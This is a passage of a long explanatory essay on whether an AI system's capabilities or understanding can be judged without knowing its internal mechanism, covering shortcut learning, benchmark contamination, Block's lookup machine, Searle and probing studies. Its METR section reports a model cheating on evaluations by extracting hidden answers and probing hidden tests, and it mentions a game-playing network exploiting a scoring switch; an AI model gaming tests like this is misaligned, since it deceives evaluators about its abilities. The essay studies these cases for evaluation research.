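Still, most proposed explanations of a network are wrong, and experiments can show it. Hu and colleagues also point to some encouraging results. When researchers train several autoencoders on the same model, the individual features may vary, but the broader regions of activity they cover stay much the same. In some circuits, the algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size even when different components carry it out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary, as long as the one you have predicts what the network will do and lets you change it reliably. This is reasonable for an engineer, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model really reasoned from Dallas to Texas, because two explanations could make equally good predictions and differ on that point.

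### What the researchers say they know

Research from 2023 also does not support Andreessen Horowitz's claim that year that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models, which the firm offered as an assurance about open-source models. OpenAI's project counted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons as readable. In Anthropic's small one-layer model, Cammarata recalls, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The nearly complete explanation was of a network that did modular addition, and Nanda, who had produced it, was in a good position to say that the firm's claim was false.

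Interpretability researchers have since been fairly consistent about how much remains unexplained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) set out what the field still lacked, starting with better methods and better ideas of what those methods should look for. Its many contributors included Nanda, Ameisen's colleagues Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, and researchers at several universities, so the list came from within the field and from more than one laboratory. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

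Some of these people have reasons to stress how much remains to be done, because it helps them argue for funding. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has an incentive to emphasize what is achievable. But the admissions agree with the researchers' published results, and even Cammarata does not claim to have explained how a language model works. Ameisen describes his team's procedure as poking at parts of a model and turning them off to see what stops. He says you would hardly ever do that with an ordinary program, but you would "if you're trying to understand how a mouse works".

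## Whether a capability can be established without knowing the mechanism

A critic might refuse to credit a language model with legal skill, however many law exams it passes, until shown how it reached its answers. Interpretability researchers cannot currently show this for any large model. If the critic is right, almost every published claim about what such models can do is unjustified.

### The three parts of a capability claim

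A capability claim has to specify a range of tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, and how often it succeeds. "The model is good at law" is too vague to be right or wrong. A more specific claim might be that a model correctly answers 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in bar examinations, at the first attempt and without internet access. Changing any of these parts produces a different claim, which may be false. The same model might do badly at advising a client who has left out half the facts.

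None of the three parts of a capability claim refers to anything inside the system, so the claim looks more like one about how fast a kettle boils than one about its heating coil. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart similarly argues that when a network predicts something such as the weather, a record of successful predictions is evidence that it gets from inputs to outputs correctly, even if nobody knows whether it contains an explanation of the weather. He notes the complication that networks often get some cases wrong. This matters less for a capability claim, which allows for failures by stating a rate.

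### Proofs that a computer checks

The critic's premise that establishing a capability requires knowing its mechanism fails most clearly when people can check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language with a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but a finished proof contains no such gaps. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

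*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which several agents, all running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, work separately on the same theorem. Each agent edits a draft proof, runs it through the proof checker Lean, and uses any error messages to decide on the next edit. Nobody can explain why Gemini proposes one step rather than another, but the correctness of the final proof doesn't depend on that explanation.

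In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on old problems in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions, by the count in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That title gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after somebody found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

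Somebody has to read the manuscripts without Lean proofs, as with any new mathematical paper. OpenAI says that some may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results. Reading the manuscripts will take a long time because it is hard to establish that such proofs are correct without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged of an earlier set of research problems. But the experts don't need to look inside the model either, just as a referee can find a sign error in a paper without knowing anything about the author's brain.

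noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that even a complete Lean proof guarantees only the statement as somebody wrote it, so a human reader still has to decide whether that statement is the intended conjecture. The two can easily differ. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this could write a famous conjecture in a form that is much easier to prove.

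Lean also does not check whether an idea is new. Scientific American reported that experts who read the August manuscripts said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. This does not make the proofs less valid, but it makes them weaker evidence that the model can make progress when people are stuck.

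A valid proof shows that the model succeeded once, but a capability claim also needs a success rate. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of open problems the model solves, because one family can contain several results and some of the unformalized proofs may be wrong. OpenAI also chose the problems and published only the results it judged significant, so there may be other successes. The conditions are unclear because OpenAI did not publish its prompts and, although most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, a few of the most striking did not follow the standard procedure. The October release is therefore strong evidence that the model can sometimes prove new theorems, but weak evidence of how often it can do so on problems of a given kind. To estimate that rate, mathematicians would need a list of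 the 4,000 problems with the outcome of each, which would help far more than a map of the model's neurons.

### Right answers by the wrong route

The critic has a better case when a system gets the right answers by a method that will fail when circumstances change. The usual example is a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to have learned to understand human language and answer questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was relying on his questioners' subtle facial expressions, a kind of cue it calls a shortcut. Investigators exposed the shortcut by hiding the questioner's face from Hans, who could then no longer answer. They did not need to know anything about a horse's brain to do this. Hans did have a remarkable ability to read faces, but his admirers were wrong about its range and the conditions it depended on.

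An electronic circuit from 1996 had a similar weakness. Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used a program to design a circuit that could tell two musical tones apart. After rearranging the components thousands of times, the program produced a circuit that worked almost perfectly, although some of the parts it needed were not connected to the rest. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the circuit failed completely when Thompson copied it to another batch of components, or even changed the temperature of the room. These tests were enough to show the circuit's limits, but Thompson had to take it apart to learn that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components.

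#### The horse pictures

Researchers sometimes discover a shortcut by looking inside a program. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two programs that recognise what is in a photograph, one a deep neural network and the other based on an older method called Fisher vectors. Both did very well on the test pictures, including those of horses. The researchers then worked backwards from a program's score for "horse", dividing it among the pixels of the picture to produce a heatmap showing which parts contributed most.

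The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the older program's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed, because people seldom look through nearly 10,000 pictures one by one. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the program could use the tag on them too, and its answers were marked correct.

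The heatmap only suggested what was wrong. To confirm it, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly reduced the older program's confidence in its answer but barely changed the neural network's confidence. They also added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and the older program changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Anyone could have done these experiments without access to the program's internals, but only if they already suspected the tag.

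The neural network also had a fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had to fill in the borders of the others, and it had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue filling that a sky produces. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps themselves, and found it only when a computer sorted the heatmaps into groups. They again confirmed the fault from outside the network, by filling in the borders differently and seeing its answers change.

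Another network in the study played a pinball video game better than people do. It had learned to nudge the table instead of using the flippers, so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. The network does get very high scores at that game, but it would be wrong to infer that it would do well on a real table, which shuts down after a few strong nudges.

#### The pneumonia patients

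In the pneumonia case, testing on new patients from the same hospitals could not have revealed the fault. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one set of records they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gets 0.5.)

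A third method, less accurate than the networks, expressed what it had learned as rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule would alarm any doctor, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that relied on the rule would correctly predict the outcomes in the records, even for patients it had never seen, because they had received the same care. The model would become dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide which patients could go home.

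People found this fault by looking inside a readable model, not the neural networks they were worried about. Caruana and colleagues write that if the readable system had learned the rule, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The inference is reasonable, but nobody had read the rule in the networks themselves. A doctor could have tested a network from outside by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks.

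The project's researchers knew several ways to repair the fault about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults there might be. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt care, and a network had learned that pregnancy made pneumonia safer. One could keep entering each patient twice with different facts, but the records that Caruana and colleagues used contain 46 facts about each patient. That makes 1,035 pairs of facts to vary, and someone with medical knowledge would have to judge the results. A doctor can check a readable model by going down a list. When Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on those records, they found the asthma pattern again. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

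Caruana (2022) remarks in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the faulty model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare with the care they usually get, and with that care asthmatics with pneumonia do die less often than other pneumonia patients. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs that care has to know what would happen without it.

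### How much a few tests can prove

These cases might suggest that tests of behaviour are never worth much, but a little arithmetic shows that they can be worth a great deal. Suppose that a system which has done well at mathematics problems is one of two things. It may be a memoriser, which has stored a large number of worked answers and solves only 10 per cent of fresh problems, or it may have a general procedure that solves 90 per cent. Before any further test, you think the two equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a test:

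new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with a general procedure ÷ chance of the result with a memoriser)

A success on a fresh problem multiplies the odds in favour of the general procedure by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, which is 9. Five successes out of five multiply them by 9⁵, which takes even odds to about 59,000 to 1. A failure divides the odds by 9, so four successes and one failure take even odds to 729 to 1. After five successes, a sceptic who started at 1,000 to 1 against the general procedure would have to put the odds at about 59 to 1 in its favour, even though nobody has looked inside the system.

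The calculation depends heavily on the problems being fresh. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all five were in the training data with their answers, and that either kind of system would then get them all right. The chance of five successes is now about 0.595 for the general procedure and about 0.010 for the memoriser. Starting from even odds, five successes therefore favour the general procedure by about 59 to 1 instead of 59,000 to 1. Taking more problems from the same source does not help. Ten successes out of ten give only about 36 to 1, because a longer perfect run is more likely to be the result of a leak. Writing five problems that cannot have leaked would be a better use of the effort.

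When two hypotheses about how a system works predict the same answers on a test, correct answers don't change the odds between them, however many there are. For example, a program that reads tags and a program that recognises horses both answer "horse" to a tagged picture of a horse, so even a thousand such pictures provide no evidence about which program you have. A few pictures of cars with the same tag would almost settle the question, because only the tag reader would answer "horse". The critic should therefore ask in which cases the rival explanations predict different answers, and whether anyone has tested the system on them.

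Different mechanisms sometimes give the same answer to every input. For example, small networks use different methods to add on a clock face, and a network's answers cannot show which method it uses. The claim that it can add does not depend on knowing the method.

### Two measurements from 2026

Both problems, leaked answers and tests that do not separate the hypotheses, affect measurements that AI companies rely on. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bugs in 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix. An automatic test that the model cannot see then checks whether the fix works. Companies used the scores for well over a year to show how good their models were at programming.

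On 23 February 2026, OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Its staff picked 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced programmers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required details missing from the description, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for repairs to faults that the description did not mention.

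That comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the set. If no one could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best model had already scored 80.9 per cent. The programmers did not review the other 362 tasks, so the figure of 59.4 per cent can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark.

These faults make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's hidden test required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this option might have been added in about version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that it had seen the release notes for that version.

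OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official repairs. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, supplied the task's description and the exact change to the code. The memoriser in the odds calculation is therefore a real possibility, at least for some tasks. OpenAI did not work out how much of any model's score came from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

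OpenAI discovered all this without explaining how any of the models work. It had programmers read the tests and used one model to question the others. This audit was enough to justify withdrawing the claim that a higher score meant a model was better at programming, although finding the stored repair inside a model and seeing whether the model used it would have revealed more.

#### Three numbers for one model

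METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is unrelated to how long a model can keep running. METR uses over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

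GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by means that the tasks did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it sent in preliminary solutions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

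| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The 71-hour figure is especially uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The two higher figures are also extrapolations beyond the longest tasks tested, which take a person about a day.

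The three figures measure different things, so none should be singled out as the model's real capability. The first measures how long a task the model completes while keeping to the rules, and the last measures how long a task it gets accepted by any means. An employer who wants working software cares about the first, while somebody worried about what the model could do to a poorly protected computer might care more about the last. Even the first figure may understate what the model could have done within the rules, since a model that steals an answer might have been able to work it out. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different figure from the same model.

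The critic's premise is partly right here, because you can't decide whether an attempt counts without knowing something about how the model got its answer. An answer obtained by cheating may be identical to one the model worked out. But you can learn how it got the answer without explaining the weights, from the commands the model ran, the code it submitted and the reasoning it wrote down, which OpenAI let METR read. METR still has to spot the cheating, so a model that hid its cheating better would receive a higher score.

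### Beyond the tested cases

Testing can support a claim about untried cases if they come from the same range as the tested ones. Suppose a model adds 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of twenty-digit numbers without a mistake. You can then be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such pairs, even though there are about 10⁴⁰ of them and you know nothing about its method.

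This reasoning has two gaps. It doesn't cover thirty-digit numbers, which were not in the draw, and it establishes only an average, which can hide a small group of cases where the model always fails. For example, adding 1 to a number made up of twenty nines requires a carry through every column. Random draws almost never produce such sums, so a model could get all of them wrong and still pass.

A mechanistic explanation would help predict whether a model can add thirty-digit numbers and handle long carries. If you knew that it adds column by column from the right, carrying as it goes and repeating the same step for every column, you would expect it to do both. If you knew that it estimates the size of the total on one path and works out the last digit on another, roughly as Anthropic found for 36 + 59, you would test long carries before relying on it. Similarly, anyone who knew how Thompson's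 circuit worked would have expected it to have trouble in a warmer room.

Knowing the mechanism helps more when more of the range is untested. The clock-face networks have only 12,769 possible sums to compute, and a computer can test them all in moments, so knowing the mechanism gives no further support to the claim that such a network can add within that range. Knowing the mechanism matters much more in a hospital, which cannot test a policy of sending asthmatics home by trying it and counting the deaths.

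Partial knowledge of a mechanism is often enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag from a single heatmap, and a single readable rule was enough to stop a clinical trial of the neural networks, though nobody had an account of the whole model in either case. Researchers also have to test their explanations against behaviour, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by adding a tag to the Ferrari, so the critic cannot insist that explanation always come before behavioural evidence.

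The critic of the law examinations can therefore ask for a further test, which is much easier to provide than an explanation of the model. Examiners could write new questions after training ends, including pairs that differ in one fact that should change the answer. If the model gets 85 per cent of these right, it can answer questions of that kind correctly about 85 per cent of the time, whether or not this amounts to understanding the law. The critic could still reasonably doubt how well it would do in a branch of law that the examiners left out.

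## Whether a system understands or reasons when its mechanism is unknown

Any method that gets the right answers is enough for a model to be able to answer law questions, but whether the model understands the law, or reasons about it, may depend on the method. People often use "understand" and "reason" to describe a process as well as a result. A student who copies a correct proof from her neighbour has produced the proof but has not reasoned her way to it.

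In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for one grandmaster to move, makes the same move against the other, and copies the reply back. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones always scores one point out of two. His ability to do this under these conditions is no evidence that he understands chess. A game against a single opponent would expose him, but Block wanted a case that no test of behaviour could expose.

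### A machine that looks up its replies

Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use the ones his Aunt Bertha would give. The list is finite because the number of words and the time are limited. When someone types a sentence, a simple machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

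Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed for an hour, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The philosopher Michael Dummett had thought instead that a robot which used language in all the essential ways would have as much claim as a person to know what words mean, however it worked inside. Block agrees that a system can be intelligent without working as we do, and he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had a very different psychology. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as searching a list, are not good enough for intelligence.

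*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. Block had already considered one possible sign of this in the behaviour: the machine could not discuss news more recent than its list. He answered that the programmers could have the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years, since an intelligent person can be ignorant of current events.

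### Why no real system is such a table

If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most possible sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves a huge number. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If only two could, there would be about 10³⁰, and a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights could not hold a separate entry for each.

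Block knew about this problem, and estimated that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of "intelligent" as "able to converse sensibly". Even a machine too big for the universe would be a counterexample to that definition. This is a good reply to someone defending the definition, but it doesn't support the suspicion that an actual chatbot is such a machine.

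A language model that replies sensibly to a paragraph nobody has written before cannot have looked up the whole paragraph, so it must have some shorter procedure that works for many paragraphs. This does not show that the procedure amounts to understanding. A simple adding machine can add any two twenty-digit numbers, about 10⁴⁰ pairs, without storing the answers, and few people would say it understands arithmetic.

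The count also doesn't rule out a mixture of memory and tricks. Block suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with the methods of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. The program looked for key words, and a remark containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It rarely fooled anyone who set out to test it, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Language models certainly store some text, such as the programming repairs that Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce. Researchers have to study a model to find out how much of its success comes from memory, tricks or something more general.

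### "It only predicts the next word"

Some people think we already know enough about the mechanism to settle the matter. In its commonest form, their argument is:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next word understands anything.
3. So a language model understands nothing.

A language model produces text one token at a time, although later training rewards whole answers. "Predicts the next word" describes this task but not the method the model uses to do it. The small network that adds on a clock face learned only to supply the token after an equals sign, and it does so with sines and cosines. A stored table of the answers would fit the same description. The claim that a system can't understand because it only predicts the next word would have to hold for every possible method of prediction, and the word "only" gives no reason to believe that.

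Walid Saba of Northeastern University supplies a reason in Communications of the ACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*. His argument has these steps:

1. A neural network answers by finding the most similar thing in its training data, like a "fuzzy" version of a lookup table.
2. To understand addition, a system must have variables, so that its rule for adding m and n works for every m and n.
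3. Neural networks have no such variables.
4. So a neural network does not understand addition, and will always fail on cases unlike those it trained on.

This argument is better because it is about the algorithm. But the claim about similar examples is false of at least one network. The clock-face network combines angles, which lets it correctly answer sums that were not in its training data. If it had copied the answer to the most similar sum, it would usually have been wrong by one. This network is not evidence against Saba's claim about unfamiliar cases, however, because it cannot represent a number above 112.

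Saba also makes testable predictions. For example, he writes that language models will always fail to recognize that "Barcelona" can mean a city, a football team and a body of voters in one sentence, and that they cannot reason with variables that stand for every object of some kind. Results since then count against the second prediction, because models have produced proofs about all numbers or objects of a given kind that the proof checker Lean has accepted. Saba could reply that the models still have no internal variables, but then he could no longer use their failures as evidence.

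#### "It only computes"

A broader argument covers every program, whether or not it predicts words. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, takes it from the philosopher John Searle:

1. Following rules about the shapes of symbols is not enough to give the symbols meaning.
2. A program consists entirely of such rules.
3. Minds have thoughts with meaning.
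4. So programs are not minds.

Searle supported the claim about rules with a thought experiment. He imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English and piles of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass out. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are questions about a story, and the ones he passes out are excellent answers. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The size of the table in Block's example doesn't matter here, because the rule book can be any program. Bishop applies the argument even to a complete simulation of a human brain.

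The usual objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Bishop replies that Searle would find a joke funny if he heard it in English, but if he received it in Chinese, he might pass out a suitable response without ever feeling the laughter. This shows that Searle doesn't get the Chinese joke, which people who make the objection already accept. It doesn't show that the whole system fails to get it, unless Searle must feel whatever the system understands. Bishop also makes feeling part of understanding, so his conclusion is partly about consciousness. Someone who says that a model understands a contract may mean only that it can work out what follows from the clauses.

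Bishop also gives examples of mistakes, such as a network that classified a specially patterned toy turtle as a rifle, and Siri's response when someone asked it to add a "liter of books" to a shopping list. These mistakes are evidence about those systems, but his argument is about computing as such. He would therefore have to say that a later system understood nothing even if it made no such mistakes.

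### The same argument about neurons

An accurate description of a system's small parts can leave out understanding even if the system has it. Suppose neuroscientists completed an account like Hodgkin and Huxley's for every cell in a human brain. Someone could then argue that a brain only moves charged atoms through membranes, that nothing that only does this can understand anything, and therefore that no person understands anything. That conclusion is absurd, so this kind of argument must be flawed.

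Searle's defenders answer that their argument is about programs, not small parts. A program is a pattern of steps that almost any material can carry out, whereas charged atoms in a brain have physical effects of their own. On this view, a computer that simulates a brain doesn't understand anything, just as a computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get anything wet. Block describes a similar case, in which a computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. He thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating the movements of particles to mimic you.

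This answer separates brains from programs, but only by assuming that understanding comes from some physical property of brains rather than from the pattern of their activity. Nobody has identified such a property, so an argument that began with how computers are known to work now also depends on something we don't know about brains.

Saba can answer more simply. He objects that networks lack variables, and a brain made of neurons might have them. But then a network of artificial units might have them too. As Bishop recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that a suitable network of very simple units can carry out any finite logical expression. The proof does not settle whether training produces the right arrangement in a given model, which is a matter for experiment.

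### "Nobody knows how brains do it"

The opposite argument starts from ignorance about brains. With its steps filled in, it is:

1. Human brains produce understanding.
2. Nobody knows how they do it.
3. So nobody knows what a system needs in order to understand.
4. So nobody can show that a language model lacks what it needs.
5. So nobody may deny that a language model understands.

If not knowing what understanding requires prevents anyone from denying that a model understands, it also prevents anyone from claiming that the model does. The argument is also too broad, because it would prevent anyone from denying that a toaster understands.

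Most people are confident that a toaster doesn't understand anything, and they have reason to be, because we can know that a system lacks something without having a full account of what it lacks. Block draws a comparison with life: if a definition implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without a detailed theory of life. He cannot say exactly what a mind needs, though he suggests it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he is sure that searching a list is not enough. So not knowing how brains understand doesn't mean that we know nothing about what a system needs in order to understand.

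Partial knowledge can also be evidence, even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose a model solves fewer arithmetic problems when someone changes only the people's names. If this drop is four times as likely in a model that matches familiar wording as in one that works out the sums, then even odds between the two become 4 to 1 in favour of matching. This inference doesn't require a theory of the brain. Similarity to humans may also be evidence. Searle attributed mental states to apes and dogs partly because they are made of similar material to us, though critics thought this was a weak basis for such a large conclusion.

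A modest version of the argument from ignorance still holds. Anyone who claims that a model does not understand because it lacks a particular ingredient, such as a body or living cells, should give a reason to think that understanding requires it. Until someone does, the claim remains uncertain.

### What researchers have found inside

In Othello, players place black and white discs on a board and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A small program could read the position of the discs from the network's activity. When the researchers changed this activity to match a different position, the network's predictions of legal moves changed too. Nanda and colleagues then found that the position was easier to read when each disc was classified by whether it belonged to the player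 about to move, rather than by its color. These studies are strong evidence against the claim that a network trained to predict the next item can learn only which items tend to follow which.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks use the board when they learn something new. They used a few examples to teach each network a made-up yes-or-no question whose answer depended only on the position. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, so they checked whether the network gave the same answer for such lists. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a transformer (the design used in most language models) scored 0.70 after training on Othello. The same design scored 0.71 without that training. Some other designs did improve with training.

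When the researchers had networks reconstruct the board, the results often had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. So finding a representation of the board inside a network does not show that the network represents the game completely and can use that representation for other purposes.

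#### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues did a more striking experiment with planets. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets going round a sun, and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. They wanted to know whether it had also learned the law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

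Here F is the force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers gave the trained network 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19m₁. The program found the correct law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

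The comparison is not quite fair, because the network saw only positions. Calculating the force on a planet requires its mass, which is hard to infer from its path in a simulation where planets don't pull on each other, because the mass makes almost no difference to the path. This may explain part of the failure. But a network that used Newton's law and had to guess the mass should still have predicted weaker forces at greater distances, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

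The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits extremely well without behaving as if it had learned the law behind them, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them. This is evidence against inferring understanding from good predictions, though not evidence that neural networks cannot learn such laws. Vafa and colleagues note that another team recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a different kind of network, after building his laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the transformer failed, which it describes as still unclear.

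#### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a dispute about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave such models puzzles and made each puzzle harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

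Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255. All the reasoning models the researchers tested got almost no answers right once the puzzles were hard enough. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

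*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. It reported preliminary tests in which models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always succeeded in writing a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves, at ten tokens each, would take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But by the same estimate, eight disks need only about 2,500 tokens, so the token limit doesn't explain why the failures began at eight.

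Occasional slips might explain more. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 73 per cent with five disks (0.99³¹), 8 per cent with eight (0.99²⁵⁵) and about 1 in 30,000 with ten (0.99¹⁰²³). The success rate can fall sharply even if the model is as good at each move as before. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

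*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. A model should not lose marks for failing those. But Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a river-crossing puzzle solvable in 11 moves, although it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle may be rare on the web. If so, a model's success may depend more on how often it has seen a puzzle than on the length of the solution, which supports part of Saba's claim about similar examples.

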